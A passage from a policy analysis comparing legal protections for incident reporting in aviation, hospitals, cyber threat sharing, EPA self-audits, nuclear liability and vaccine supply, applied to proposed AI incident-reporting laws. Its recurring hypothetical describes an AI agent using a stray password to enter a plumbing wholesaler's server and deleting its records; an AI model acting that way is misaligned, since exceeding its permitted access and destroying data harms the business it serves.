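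In 1985 the number of reported near mid-air collisions rose again, to 777, while mid-air collisions fell to 24, the second-lowest total in 20 years. There was no minimum distance for a near collision, so a pilot could report anything that felt too close. According to GAO, the congressional audit office, the FAA did not conclude that the risk of a collision had fallen when reports declined in 1988.

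Voluntary reports can also be misleading about where the danger is. The FAA's 1968 study found that most hazardous near collisions happened in crowded airspace around large airports with air traffic control. The National Transportation Safety Board examined that year's 38 actual collisions and found that most happened in uncongested airspace, at or near airports without air traffic control. Everyone who died in them was in a general aviation aircraft, a category that includes private planes.

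Extra reports also bring diminishing returns. NASA, which runs ASRS, issued 130 alert bulletins in the program's first quarter, about one for every 11 reports. In 2023 it expected to issue 243, or roughly one for every 400. The early reports may have exposed the most obvious hazards, and NASA may have become more selective about issuing alerts. Either way, an AI agency should not expect ten times as many incident reports to reveal ten times as many dangers.

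### What the 2005 patient safety act protects

Hospitals resemble AI developers more closely than pilots do, because they are organisations that face lawsuits from injured people. In *To Err Is Human* (1999), the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. It recommended legal protection for information that hospitals collect to learn from those errors. Congress provided this protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005.

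The act protects "patient safety work product". This is usually information that could improve care and that a hospital or other provider assembles for a patient safety organisation and then reports to it. Patient safety organisations are bodies that the federal health department has listed for this purpose. Hospital associations or private companies run many of them. Like NASA, they analyse reports and cannot punish anyone. The act also protects the organisation's own analyses and the hospital's deliberations inside its reporting system.

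A patient's lawyer can't obtain this material in discovery or use it in court, and a state licensing board can't use it to discipline a doctor. There are a few exceptions. For example, a judge can release it for a criminal trial after reading it privately and finding that it contains important evidence of a crime and that the evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere. The health department can fine people who knowingly or recklessly break confidentiality.

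Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a blood thinner. Her account of how she misread the label is protected if she wrote it for the reporting system, and so is the hospital's analysis of why the two labels looked alike. The chart recording the dose, the patient's bill, the pharmacy's records and anything else that exists separately from the reporting system are not protected. Sending a copy of the chart to a patient safety organisation doesn't make the chart protected. Moran's bill for AI incidents makes much the same distinction between a report and the original facts.

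### How state courts narrowed the privilege

Hospitals also keep records because state law requires it, and the 2005 act does not remove that duty. The main dispute has been over documents used both to meet state requirements and to report safety information under the act.

In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the family of a woman who died after spinal surgery wanted an incident report from the hospital's patient safety system. Kentucky required hospitals to have incident reports, and the state's Supreme Court held that the federal act did not protect information that would normally go into one. Two years later, in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*, the same court narrowed that ruling, letting hospitals keep material in the protected system as long as they met their state obligations another way.

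Florida's Supreme Court went further in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017). Voters had amended the state constitution in 2004 to give patients access to records of "adverse medical incidents". The court held that the federal act did not override this right, and that the act's protection for work product did not cover records that state law required the hospital to create or keep.

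The federal health department's 2016 guidance supported a fairly narrow reading of the privilege. Under it, a record that a hospital creates to satisfy an outside obligation is not protected, even if the hospital also sends it to a patient safety organisation. Federal judges have disagreed on how much a second purpose matters. In 2024 a federal appeals court held, in *In re BayCare Medical Group*, that a document could be privileged even if the hospital had not created it solely for the patient safety organisation.

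These disputes show a weakness of privilege as an incentive. A nurse deciding in 2010 how candid to be could not have known how her state's courts would rule in 2014 or 2017. AI developers would face similar uncertainty under a statute that protected only voluntary reports. California already requires them to report some incidents, and a court might treat the voluntary and required reports as one set of documents.

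### How many hospitals joined, and why

The health department's inspector general surveyed a sample of general acute-care hospitals and found that 59% worked with a patient safety organisation (*Patient Safety Organizations: Hospital Participation, Value, and Challenges*, 2019). Nearly all of those considered the work valuable, and 80% said the feedback had helped them prevent future harm. The survey measured the hospitals' opinions but not whether fewer patients were injured.

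Hospitals that stayed out often said the programme duplicated their existing safety work. Uncertainty about the legal protection was another obstacle. The inspector general also found that the national database had made slow progress, partly because hospitals and patient safety organisations had trouble fitting their reports into the government's standard format. The database's first results appeared in 2019, 14 years after Congress passed the act.

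The 59% figure overstates the effect of the privilege alone. Since 2017, the Affordable Care Act has required hospitals with more than 50 beds to work with a patient safety organisation, or show that they take part in a comparable safety programme, before they can join the networks of insurance plans sold on its marketplaces. For a hospital that depends on those insurers, this requirement may matter more than the privilege. The comparison is also hard because nearly every state already had some privilege for peer review, in which doctors examine one another's work, before 2005. Congress was adding to existing protection, so a modest response would not prove that hospitals are indifferent to legal risk.

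The inspector general's findings suggest that K, the commercial and practical downside of sharing, was a large part of the problem. If a hospital sees the programme as duplicate paperwork, a court ruling that strengthens the privilege won't persuade it to join. A common format that is easier to use, or a rule that lets one report satisfy several programmes, might persuade it.

### What injured patients give up

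Patients' lawyers object that the privilege hides the best evidence from the people who need it most. A hospital may know exactly why a patient died but be able to withhold its findings, leaving the family to pay experts to reach the same conclusion. Florida's voters seem to have objected to this secrecy too.

Supporters reply that the family can still use the chart, question the nurse under oath and hire its own expert. The family does have these options, but charts can be incomplete, and by the time the nurse testifies, she may have forgotten what she told investigators in the week of the incident. Supporters also argue that without the privilege, staff might never have written the candid analysis. This is plausible, and the fall in Danish aviation reports lends it some support, but neither the participation figures nor the hospitals' own opinions can show how often it is true.

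The reply would be weaker for AI incidents. A patient has a legal right to see the chart before deciding whether to sue, but the wholesaler would have to sue to see the agent's logs. It could do that only if it had already worked out that an AI agent deleted its records.

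## Did legal protection increase company reports of cyber threats and pollution?

In 2015 Congress gave legal protection to companies that share information about cyberattacks. Hundreds of organisations joined the government's information exchange over the next five years, but in 2018 only nine of its 252 members contributed anything. Polluters report their own violations, though usually minor ones. They seem to do so more often where a state waives the penalty, and they also do so more often after regulators have pursued them.

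As in medicine, most of the potential reporters in both fields are organisations that can be sued.

### What the 2015 act covers

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. Cyber threat indicators describe an attack or a weakness, such as the internet address of a server that sends malicious software. Defensive measures are ways to detect or block an attack. Before sharing either, a company must remove personal details not directly related to the threat, according to IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by several federal inspectors general.

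Besides barring lawsuits over sharing and providing an antitrust exemption, the act exempts shared information from disclosure under public-records requests and preserves legal privilege, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The law firm Hunton says it also limits how regulators can use the information. Prosecutors can still use it in cases involving certain listed crimes.

An AI developer might struggle to fit a report about its own product's misbehaviour within the act. The act defines a threat as, roughly, an action on or through an information system that may lead to unauthorised harm to a system or its data, and it excludes actions that only break consumer terms of service.

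| What the developer wants to share | Covered? |
|---|---|
| How hackers stole a model's weights | Yes |
| How an agent used a stray password to enter a company's server | Probably |
| Why the model's training led it to use the password | Doubtful |
| A user's trick for getting weapons instructions from a chatbot | Probably not |
| A conversation in which a chatbot encouraged suicide | No |

In the hypothetical incident, the developer could safely tell other companies how its agent entered the plumbing wholesaler's server. It is less clear whether the act covers an explanation of why the model did it, although a rival developer would learn more from that.

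The House-passed defence bill would add a definition of AI to the act and address the use of AI for cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk. A definition alone would not make a chatbot's harmful advice count as a cyber threat under the act. Latta's proposed antitrust exemption borrows some of the act's definitions but has its own list of AI risks.

### Two lapses and three extensions

The act expired after ten years, on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. Congress revived it on 12 November until 30 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It lapsed again for a few days, until President Trump signed another extension on 3 February. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that this extension ran to the end of September and applied retroactively from the original expiry date.

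A third extension keeps the act in force until 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew it through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a free-speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

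### Did sharing fall when the protection lapsed?

CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) notes that for six weeks in autumn 2025, companies had no legal protection under the act for sharing threat information. This might have been a useful test, because if fear of lawsuits had held companies back before 2015, they should have shared less when the protection disappeared.

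No official count of sharing during those weeks appears to have been published. The inspectors general's joint report, issued in December 2025, covers only 2023 and 2024. Before the lapse, officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs the government's automated exchange, told auditors that the volume of shared information would probably fall. These officials had a stake in the matter because their programme might lose funding.

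Law firms treated the lapse as important. Morrison Foerster told companies in *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* that the expiry had "quietly reshaped" how they should approach sharing. Davis Wright Tremaine advised them to prepare for another lapse. Their advice may have made clients more cautious, but neither firm measured whether it did.

In a July 2026 letter lobbying for the act's renewal, several industry associations told House leaders that the administration considered it essential to Gold Eagle, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Gold Eagle is a new Treasury clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and fix software vulnerabilities. The associations' claim is plausible, but their members would also benefit from the protection they were asking Congress to keep.

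Even a good count of how much companies shared would be hard to interpret. The first lapse coincided with the shutdown, so any fall in sharing might have happened because government staff were absent. Companies may also have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protection, which it eventually did retroactively. And the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* notes that the automated exchange might be able to continue without the act, because the government had started building it under other legal powers.

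### Who joined the automated exchange?

The exchange, called Automated Indicator Sharing, opened in March 2016. Members connect their computers to it and can send and receive threat indicators for free. The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) has audited it about every two years. The figures below come mainly from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), and the 2016 indicator count comes from its *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020).

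| Year | Federal members | Other members | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | Nearly 0.2 million |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The act's protections stayed the same throughout this period, so they can't explain the rise and fall. The table also can't show whether the act increased sharing, because the exchange did not exist before the act. The exchange may have grown early on simply because it was new and free.

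The indicator counts are also unreliable. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reports that auditors could not validate the agency's figures for 2019 and 2020, partly because agency staff had no direct access to the databases. The totals can count an indicator twice if the agency sends it to both federal and non-federal members.

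The apparent recovery in 2024 came mostly from one company, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March and passed on data from its own customers. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the public feed and 83% of those in the federal feed. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, which suggests the same ones appeared in both feeds. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, a rise of less than 40% on 2023 rather than nearly tenfold.

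### Members that read but did not write

Only two of the exchange's 188 members contributed indicators in 2017, and nine of 252 did in 2018. The act already protected the members that contributed nothing, so the lack of a statute cannot explain why they didn't contribute. Some may have doubted that the protection would hold up in court. But members received the feed whether or not they contributed, so Gordon and colleagues' free-rider model would also predict few contributions.

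These figures miss some sharing, because a company can also send indicators through an industry group or a commercial security product connected to the exchange. Indicators also reach the government through other federal programmes, such as the Energy Department's use of devices at the edges of companies' networks to gather threat data and the FBI's exchanges with companies during investigations. The inspectors general concluded in 2025 that sharing had improved across the government over the previous two years, even though the automated exchange had far fewer members than in 2020.

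The auditors' interviews suggest that practical problems kept many organisations from contributing. In the 2020 audit, members complained about incompatible file formats and wanted training in how to send information back. The 2022 audit found that smaller companies lacked the staff and resources to share. They could email a written report but had difficulty converting it into the format the exchange required.

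Some federal agencies were also reluctant to share data, even though they have much less to fear from private lawsuits over sharing. In 2025 the cyber agency told auditors that some did not want to spend resources preparing their data for outsiders, while others thought they had nothing unique to offer. Some companies would probably hold back for the same reasons, however strong their legal protection.

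The interviews are weak evidence, though. The 2025 auditors asked 135 members for their views and heard from ten, all of them private. Those ten found the exchange useful, but members that had lost interest were presumably less likely to answer.

### Why did sharing collapse between 2020 and 2022?

The number of indicators fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped supplying about 9 million of them. The drop is therefore weak evidence about companies' behaviour. The agency stopped because of "unspecified security concerns" about transferring information from its own system, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The federal feed shrank from about 9.5 million indicators in 2021 to 0.4 million in 2022. If the audits' totals are comparable, the other feeds hardly changed, carrying roughly 404,000 indicators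 in 2021 and 396,000 in 2022.

The loss of members is more worrying. The Record reports that the inspector general blamed it partly on the cyber agency's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. The agency also stopped promoting the exchange for a time, starting in May 2022, and at least one major organisation learned of the service only through its own research. But non-federal membership had already fallen from 252 to 129 between 2020 and 2021, so the pause cannot explain the largest drop. The further fall in 2023 may have had a technical cause, since the agency shut down the old version of the exchange that May.

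Members also had reason to doubt that the feed was useful. Of the 17 that gave feedback for the 2020 audit, 11 said the indicators lacked the context they needed to act. Six had to buy or find more information elsewhere, and five called the programme effective or helpful. Two years later, members still complained about missing context. Some indicators were false alarms, which can lead a company to block harmless internet traffic. The agency has since added scores that show how confident it is in an indicator, so that members can ignore the weaker ones.

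### How the EPA rewards companies that report themselves

A promise of lower penalties is worth more to polluters than to companies that hold cyber threat indicators, because environmental regulators can fine companies for the violations they hide, while the cyber agency cannot fine a company for withholding an indicator.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its audit policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. The policy divides a fine into two parts. One part recovers what the company saved by breaking the rule, and the other punishes it according to the seriousness of the violation. The EPA waives the second part entirely if the company meets nine conditions, including these:

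- it found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme that no law or permit required;
- it reported the violation within 21 days of finding it, before a regulator or a claimant would probably have done so;
- it corrected the violation, usually within 60 days, and took steps to prevent another;
- it had not committed the same or a closely related violation at that site in the previous three years;
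- the violation did not cause serious actual harm.

A company that meets every condition except the systematic audit gets a 75% reduction in the punitive part of the penalty. The EPA also generally does not recommend criminal charges against companies that qualify. The policy does not stop injured neighbours from suing.

Suppose a factory saved $30,000 by breaking a rule, and the punitive part of the fine would be $100,000.

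| What the factory does | Fine |
|---|---|
| Reports a violation found in a systematic audit | $30,000 |
| Reports a violation found by chance | $55,000 |
| Stays silent and gets away with it | $0 |
| Stays silent and gets caught | $130,000 |

If the factory has a 10% chance of getting caught, silence costs it $13,000 on average, so it would rather stay silent than report and pay $30,000. If the chance is 40%, silence costs $52,000 on average and the factory should report. The break-even point is about 23%. In practice the chance may have to be higher, because a factory that reports must also pay for repairs it might otherwise put off.

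The EPA could attract more reports by also waiving the first part of the fine, but that would be a complete pardon, which Kaplow and Shavell advise against on theoretical grounds.

### What states added

Oregon gave environmental audits a legal privilege in 1993, and more than 20 other states later passed laws offering privilege, immunity or both. The privilege covers the company's audit report. The immunity generally covers penalties for violations that the company reports and corrects, not compensation for people it has injured, so it is closer to a reduced penalty than to the immunity for harm that SB 3444 offered AI developers.

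Texas law limits the use of companies' environmental audits as evidence and gives companies immunity from some state penalties for violations they disclose. The EPA opposed such laws because they could hide evidence and weaken enforcement, and it pressed some states to narrow them. A state usually can't waive federal penalties, so a company with state immunity may still face penalties from the EPA.

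### Was it the immunity or the inspectors?

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tried to separate the effects of enforcement and immunity in *Coerced Confessions* (2008). They collected disclosures made under the EPA's audit policy and compared facilities according to how regulators had treated them. Facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if they had recently faced certain enforcement measures, and also if they had immunity for violations they disclosed.

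This comparison is the best evidence that legal protection can increase company reports. It does not show how well immunity would work without enforcement, because states that offered it still had inspectors. The comparison is also observational. Regulators tend to pursue facilities they already suspect, and those facilities may have more violations to disclose. States that pass immunity laws may also differ from their neighbours in other ways.

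Sarah Stafford reached a similar conclusion about inspections in *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007), which used records of hazardous-waste enforcement and disclosures. Facilities that were inspected often were more likely to report their own violations. Those that reported were also less likely to be inspected afterwards, and the reduction was larger for facilities with poor compliance records. Companies might therefore report minor violations to keep inspectors from finding serious ones.

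In a 1995 Price Waterhouse survey, which the EPA cited when it issued its policy, more than 90% of the companies that ran audits said they did so partly to find and correct violations before government inspectors found them. A 1998 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no clear connection between state audit laws and how much auditing companies did. This does not contradict Short and Toffel, since immunity may persuade a company to report what its existing audits find without persuading it to run more of them.

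### Did companies disclose only minor violations?

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities under the EPA's policy, which the agency treated as a success. But in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations companies disclosed with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement, and concluded that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. Many concerned paperwork, such as failing to file a required report, rather than pollution itself.

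In one of the policy's best-known cases, the telephone company GTE settled some 600 violations at 314 sites in 1998. Most were failures to tell emergency planners about hazardous materials kept at the sites or to prepare plans for spills. GTE paid about $52,000, the amount it had saved by not complying. Its reports had some value, because firefighters need to know if a burning building contains sulphuric acid, but they did not reveal any hidden pollution.

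The pattern has several possible reasons. Paperwork violations are easy to find in an audit and cheap to correct. The policy also excludes violations that cause serious harm, which partly explains why those reported under it tend to be minor. A company that discovers a serious leak may also fear lawsuits from its neighbours, whose claims the EPA cannot waive.

Regulators can still learn something about a company from minor disclosures. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators shifted attention away from facilities that reported themselves, and that those facilities later improved their compliance and environmental performance. On average, the regulators seem to have been right to trust them, though some facilities may have disclosed minor problems to hide larger ones.

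### Protection without inspections or useful information in return

A voluntary AI reporting scheme that offered only a use restriction would be more like the cyber exchange than the EPA's policy. Developers would have legal protection, but they would not fear inspection and might not learn much from taking part. The cyber figures suggest that many organisations would join to see what others had sent, but few would contribute.

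AI incident reports would also take more work than cyber indicators. A computer can send out a list of suspicious internet addresses, and the platform that supplied most of the cyber indicators in 2024 could pass on its customers' data automatically. When an AI agent deletes a wholesaler's records, someone has to investigate why and write an explanation. A common format would help with the simpler parts of the report, but the explanation would still take an engineer's time, and the wholesaler's lawyers would probably be most interested in that part.

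Restricting warnings to contributors would discourage free riding, but only if the warnings were detailed enough to be useful. A warning that an agent "misused credentials" would be as unhelpful as a cyber indicator without context. Another developer would need to know what the agent was doing, which safeguard failed and how to reproduce the fault. But requiring more detail would mean contributors had to reveal more about their models.

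Enforcement is the other way to discourage silence. Moran's bill would combine its use restriction with daily penalties for failing to report. Those penalties would deter a developer only if it believed someone might discover the incident. In the factory example, a $130,000 fine did not lead the factory to report when the chance of getting caught was only 10%. The bill would not place inspectors inside developers' test networks to make discovery more likely.

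## Did indemnities bring reluctant companies into nuclear power and vaccine supply?

Reactor builders in 1956 and vaccine makers in 1976 told the US government that they would not take part unless someone else covered the cost of a disaster. Both groups got protection. It very probably persuaded the vaccine makers, who kept their vaccine in vats until Congress acted. The evidence on nuclear power is weaker, because at least one large company was already planning a reactor and what the others would have done without protection is unknown.

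Nuclear and vaccine companies feared having to pay for accidents, and nobody was asking them for information. These cases are therefore more relevant to indemnities and immunity than to use restrictions.

### What the reactor companies told Congress

Until 1954 the federal government owned America's reactors and bore the risk. That year Congress let private companies own them, but required companies that leased government fuel to free the government from liability for any damage the fuel caused. Francis McCune of General Electric, which hoped to sell reactors, warned at the hearings that an accident could cost more than the assets of any contractor or insurer. He wanted companies to buy whatever private insurance they could and the government to cover the rest.

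Insurers were wary too. The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated the industry, let ten insurance executives study its records. They reported in 1955 that the potential catastrophe, though remote, was worse than anything known in industry. Insurers normally set premiums from past claims, and private reactors had none. A staff member told the Commission that nobody could calculate the probability or extent of the risk. According to the Commission's minutes, its staff drafted an indemnity bill on the assumption that companies needed protection to build reactors. That assumption does not establish that they did.

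In 1956 industry spokesmen told Congress that they would have to withdraw unless it limited their liability, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in a 1978 ruling. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957.

### How the act spreads a loss

By then insurers had formed pools, in which many companies each took a small share of the risk. One pool covered its first reactor in March 1957, six months before the act. The private market could offer about $60 million of cover. The act required reactor owners to buy all of it, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Nobody was liable for losses above $560 million, so the act combined an indemnity with immunity for the largest losses.

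In 1975 Congress added a requirement that every reactor owner help pay for the damage after a serious accident at any reactor. The figures below come from the Supreme Court and the Congressional Research Service (2025).

| Who pays for one accident | 1957 | 1978 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $60m | $140m | $500m |
| All reactor owners, afterwards | $0 | $315m | $15.0bn |
| Federal government | $500m | $105m | $0 |
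| Limit | $560m | $560m | $15.5bn |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the current total at more than $16 billion, probably because that figure includes a 5% surcharge on the owners.

If an accident today did $20 billion of damage to the public, the insurers would pay $500 million, and the owners of the 95 covered reactors would pay up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total. Victims would have to ask Congress for the remaining $4.5 billion.

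Reactor owners must assume all liability to the public and waive most of their legal defences, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). If a supplier's faulty valve caused an accident, the owners and their insurers would pay, and victims would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. This arrangement particularly suits suppliers, because a company that earns a modest profit on a valve has little reason to risk bankruptcy by selling it.

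### Did the act bring companies in?

Private companies were operating 63 nuclear plants by 1978. The White House memo *Enrolled Bill H.R. 15323* (1974) said that without the Price-Anderson Act, liability would be a "major, if not fatal" obstacle to the industry's growth. After four days of hearings, a federal trial court found a substantial likelihood that Duke Power could not finish and run its new plants without the act. But the plants' opponents had sought that finding, because they could challenge the act only if they showed that it had caused the construction.

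Hudson Searing, president of the New York utility Consolidated Edison, told Congress in 1955, however, that his company would build a reactor without federal money and that the lack of insurance was not stopping it. He expected insurers to solve the problem in the three or four years before the reactor could cause any harm, though he thought smaller companies might stay out of nuclear power. Representative Chet Holifield complained that companies had campaigned for private atomic power and were now asking the government for "a little incentive".

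The companies also had other incentives. The government offered to help pay for demonstration reactors and leased companies the fuel. Private companies had only recently been allowed to own reactors, so the number of reactors would probably have grown after 1957 under almost any liability rule.

Congress has kept renewing the Price-Anderson Act, most recently until the end of 2065, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024). The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) calls the indemnity for the department's own contractors cost-effective and says it has no adequate alternative. GAO likewise concluded that industry would not take the risk without financial protection. These informed opinions rest largely on what the companies say they would do. The act probably brought in suppliers and smaller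 utilities sooner. Searing's testimony suggests that some large utilities would have started without it, though perhaps only because they expected someone to provide cover before they switched their reactors on.

### Subsidy, carelessness and capped compensation

Critics call the act a subsidy because owners do not have to insure against damage above the limit. The size of that subsidy is hard to estimate. As of 2018, no accident had done more damage to the public than private insurance could cover, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018). The government's promise had therefore cost taxpayers nothing in claims from commercial reactors, but it still had value because a disaster could have happened.

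The trial court in the Duke Power case held that the act encouraged irresponsibility. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the limit on liability did not weaken the licensing of reactors and the utility itself would probably suffer the largest loss in an accident. The argument about the utility's loss is good for the plant's owner but less convincing for a supplier, which would lose only a customer.

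Compensation is the act's weakest point. Congress left the limit at $560 million from 1957 until after the 1978 ruling, while consumer prices more than doubled. Reitze and Rowe (1987) argue that the act was badly underfunded and that collecting premiums after an accident created an illusion of coverage. They wanted the electricity companies to insure themselves if the insurance industry would not provide enough cover. Payment could also be slow. Under the 2018 figures, an owner owed up to $121.3 million per reactor but no more than $19 million a year, so paying the full sum would have taken more than six years.

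The Supreme Court replied that victims might do worse without the act, since they would have to prove fault and a utility could run out of money early. Congress had also promised to take whatever action it considered necessary if damage exceeded the limit. This promise gives victims much less assurance of payment than insurance would, because the act does not specify where the money would come from.

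### The swine flu vaccine, January to December 1976

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) describes several warnings about liability that federal health officials wrote before the programme began. In early January 1976, they warned that liability might drive vaccine makers out of business. Two years earlier, a court had upheld a $200,000 award against the drug company Wyeth for a child who caught polio after taking its vaccine. Wyeth had enclosed a warning in the package, but the clinic had not passed it on to the family.

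Later that winter, a new flu strain appeared at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed about half a million Americans. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress approved $135 million for it in April. The health department asked four manufacturers for 200 million doses.

The book's chapter *Liability* describes how problems with insurance and indemnity disrupted the plan. On 8 April the manufacturer Merck learned from its insurer that cover was not feasible "at virtually any price". Merrell, which was due to make a quarter of the vaccine, broke off contract talks on 24 May and demanded an indemnity for everything except its own negligence. On 25 June an insurance trade association told officials that all four manufacturers would lose their cover for the vaccine at the end of the month. The manufacturers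 kept making the vaccine but would not bottle it.

The health department could not solve this by contract, because the Antideficiency Act forbids open-ended promises to pay. Congress was suspicious, and Representative Henry Waxman asked whether insurers were using the threat of an epidemic to "blackmail the American people", according to *Legislation*, another chapter of the book. In late July the insurers proposed a pool at very high prices, then found that nobody would cover losses above $12.5 million per manufacturer. They withdrew the offer on 30 July, when about 100 million doses were sitting in vats.

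An unrelated outbreak saved the programme. On 1 August the press began reporting an unknown and sometimes fatal disease among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania, and for four days swine flu was a possible cause. Laboratory tests ruled it out on 5 August, but by then the bill was advancing through Congress, and Ford signed it on 12 August.

*Public Law 94-380* (U.S. Congress, 1976) lists manufacturers' participation among its purposes. Anyone injured by the vaccine had to claim against the federal government, which could then recover the money from a manufacturer that had been negligent or broken its contract. The manufacturers agreed to distribute their vaccine.

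Staats (1977) concludes in *The Swine Flu Program*, an audit for Congress, that the law was effective in getting the programme started. But the first deliveries slipped from July to October, mainly because of the liability dispute, and production fell about 43 million doses short of the original estimate. The expected epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme in December after some of the more than 45 million people vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

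### Were the vaccine makers bluffing?

Officials had some reason to think the liability risk from flu vaccine was small. Between 1970 and 1975, manufacturers distributed more than 70 million doses and faced fewer than 20 claims. The largest settlement was $26,000, so settlements cost less than a cent a dose. Some officials also argued that companies had been leaving the vaccine business for years for reasons unrelated to lawsuits.

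At least some of the manufacturers might have accepted less than they got. By mid-May, lawyers for three of the four may have been ready to recommend a contract in which the government took over the duty to warn patients. In July, the manufacturers' lawyers were nearly satisfied with a revised version, but the insurers rejected it.

The insurers seem to have been truly afraid of the risk, even if their estimates were unrealistic. An insurer that was bluffing would have taken the high price it had asked for, but these insurers could not find enough others to share the risk at that price. One insurance official predicted defence costs of $9.5 billion to $25 billion even if every claim was baseless, or roughly $48 to $125 per planned dose. By December 1983 the government had paid claimants more than $73 million, or less than $2 per person vaccinated, according to the National Research Council's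 *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985).

That was far below the insurer's forecast but about 200 times an estimate based on the old settlements. The comparison is rough, because the $73 million excludes the cost of defending the claims, and a private company would have faced juries and possibly punitive damages. In one swine flu case, an appeals court said the manufacturer would have been liable under Iowa law if the 1976 act had not protected it.

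The law benefited the insurers. Once the government had become the defendant, more than 60 of them sold the manufacturers $220 million of cover for a premium of $8.65 million, which the government reimbursed. Staats expected nearly all of the premium to be profit. Congress could have insisted on a refund if few claims arrived, but the government was running out of time to negotiate with the insurers.

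The vaccine case is much better evidence than the nuclear hearings. The companies refused on a known date, left their vaccine unbottled and agreed to distribute it after the law passed. The audit names liability as the main cause of the delay, but it does not show that the companies needed such a generous law.

### How the injured were paid

The government protected the manufacturers quickly but was slow to compensate claimants. By December 1978 it had paid only 11 claims, totalling about $36,600, according to GAO. Another 3,329 claimants had sought a total of $3.16 billion, although the government had denied some of these claims and claimants had withdrawn others.

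The law had changed the defendant but not the rules of liability, so in principle claimants still had to prove fault. In June 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, dropped that requirement for people whose Guillain-Barré syndrome came from the vaccine. In practice the government accepted responsibility if symptoms began within ten weeks of the injection. The National Research Council found only six successful claims outside that group. Claimants eventually filed almost 4,000 claims and 1,000 lawsuits, according to GAO's *Processing of Claims Resulting From the Swine Flu Program*.

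### A fund for injured children

The swine flu law covered one vaccine for one emergency. In 1986 Congress created a permanent scheme for routine childhood vaccines. It pays injured people from a fund raised by a tax on each dose. They file a claim against the health department in a special federal court and do not have to prove fault. The Department of Justice's *Compensation Programs* lists an adequate supply of vaccines among the scheme's purposes.

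HRSA (2026), the federal agency that runs the scheme, counts more than 29,670 petitions since 1988. Of the 26,070 decided, 12,848 qualified for compensation, and the scheme has paid out about $5.5 billion. For 2006 to 2023, HRSA (2025) reports 10,159 compensated petitions and more than 5 billion doses distributed, or about two compensated petitions per million doses, although the agency rounds this to one.

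Manufacturers have kept supplying vaccines, but it is hard to say how much the scheme contributed. States require many of these vaccines for school, which guarantees demand. The National Research Council had also found in 1985 that successful suits over defective vaccines were very rare, though a few unpredictable rulings had convinced some lawyers that manufacturers would have to pay whatever they did. Nor was there a single sequence of refusal, law and delivery, as there was in 1976.

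The scheme is better evidence that Congress can protect companies and still compensate the people they injure, but creating a fund does not ensure that injured people are paid. According to GAO, a separate federal programme for vaccines and drugs used in emergencies had paid only about $6.5 million by June 2024, including about $400,000 for covid products. Many claimants had missed the filing deadline, and the programme was short of staff to decide the other claims.

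### Why an AI developer's refusal has less force

| | Nuclear power, 1957 | Swine flu, 1976 | Childhood vaccines, 1986 | Sharing AI test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the government need the companies? | Yes, if it wanted a private industry | Yes | Yes | Yes, for records only they hold |
| Was insurance unavailable? | Above about $60m | Yes | Sometimes, or too expensive | Probably not for ordinary accidents; perhaps for catastrophes |
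| Could they sell the product without the step they feared? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Were victims paid? | Up to a limit | Slowly, and mostly for one illness | Yes, from a fund | Not by the proposed immunity bills |

A reactor owner cannot sell electricity without running the reactor, and a vaccine maker cannot sell vaccine unless people take it. If those companies refuse the risk, the public loses the power station or the vaccine. An AI developer can refuse to share its test results and still sell the model. The public then loses information that matters, but Congress has much less reason to give up victims' claims to obtain it.

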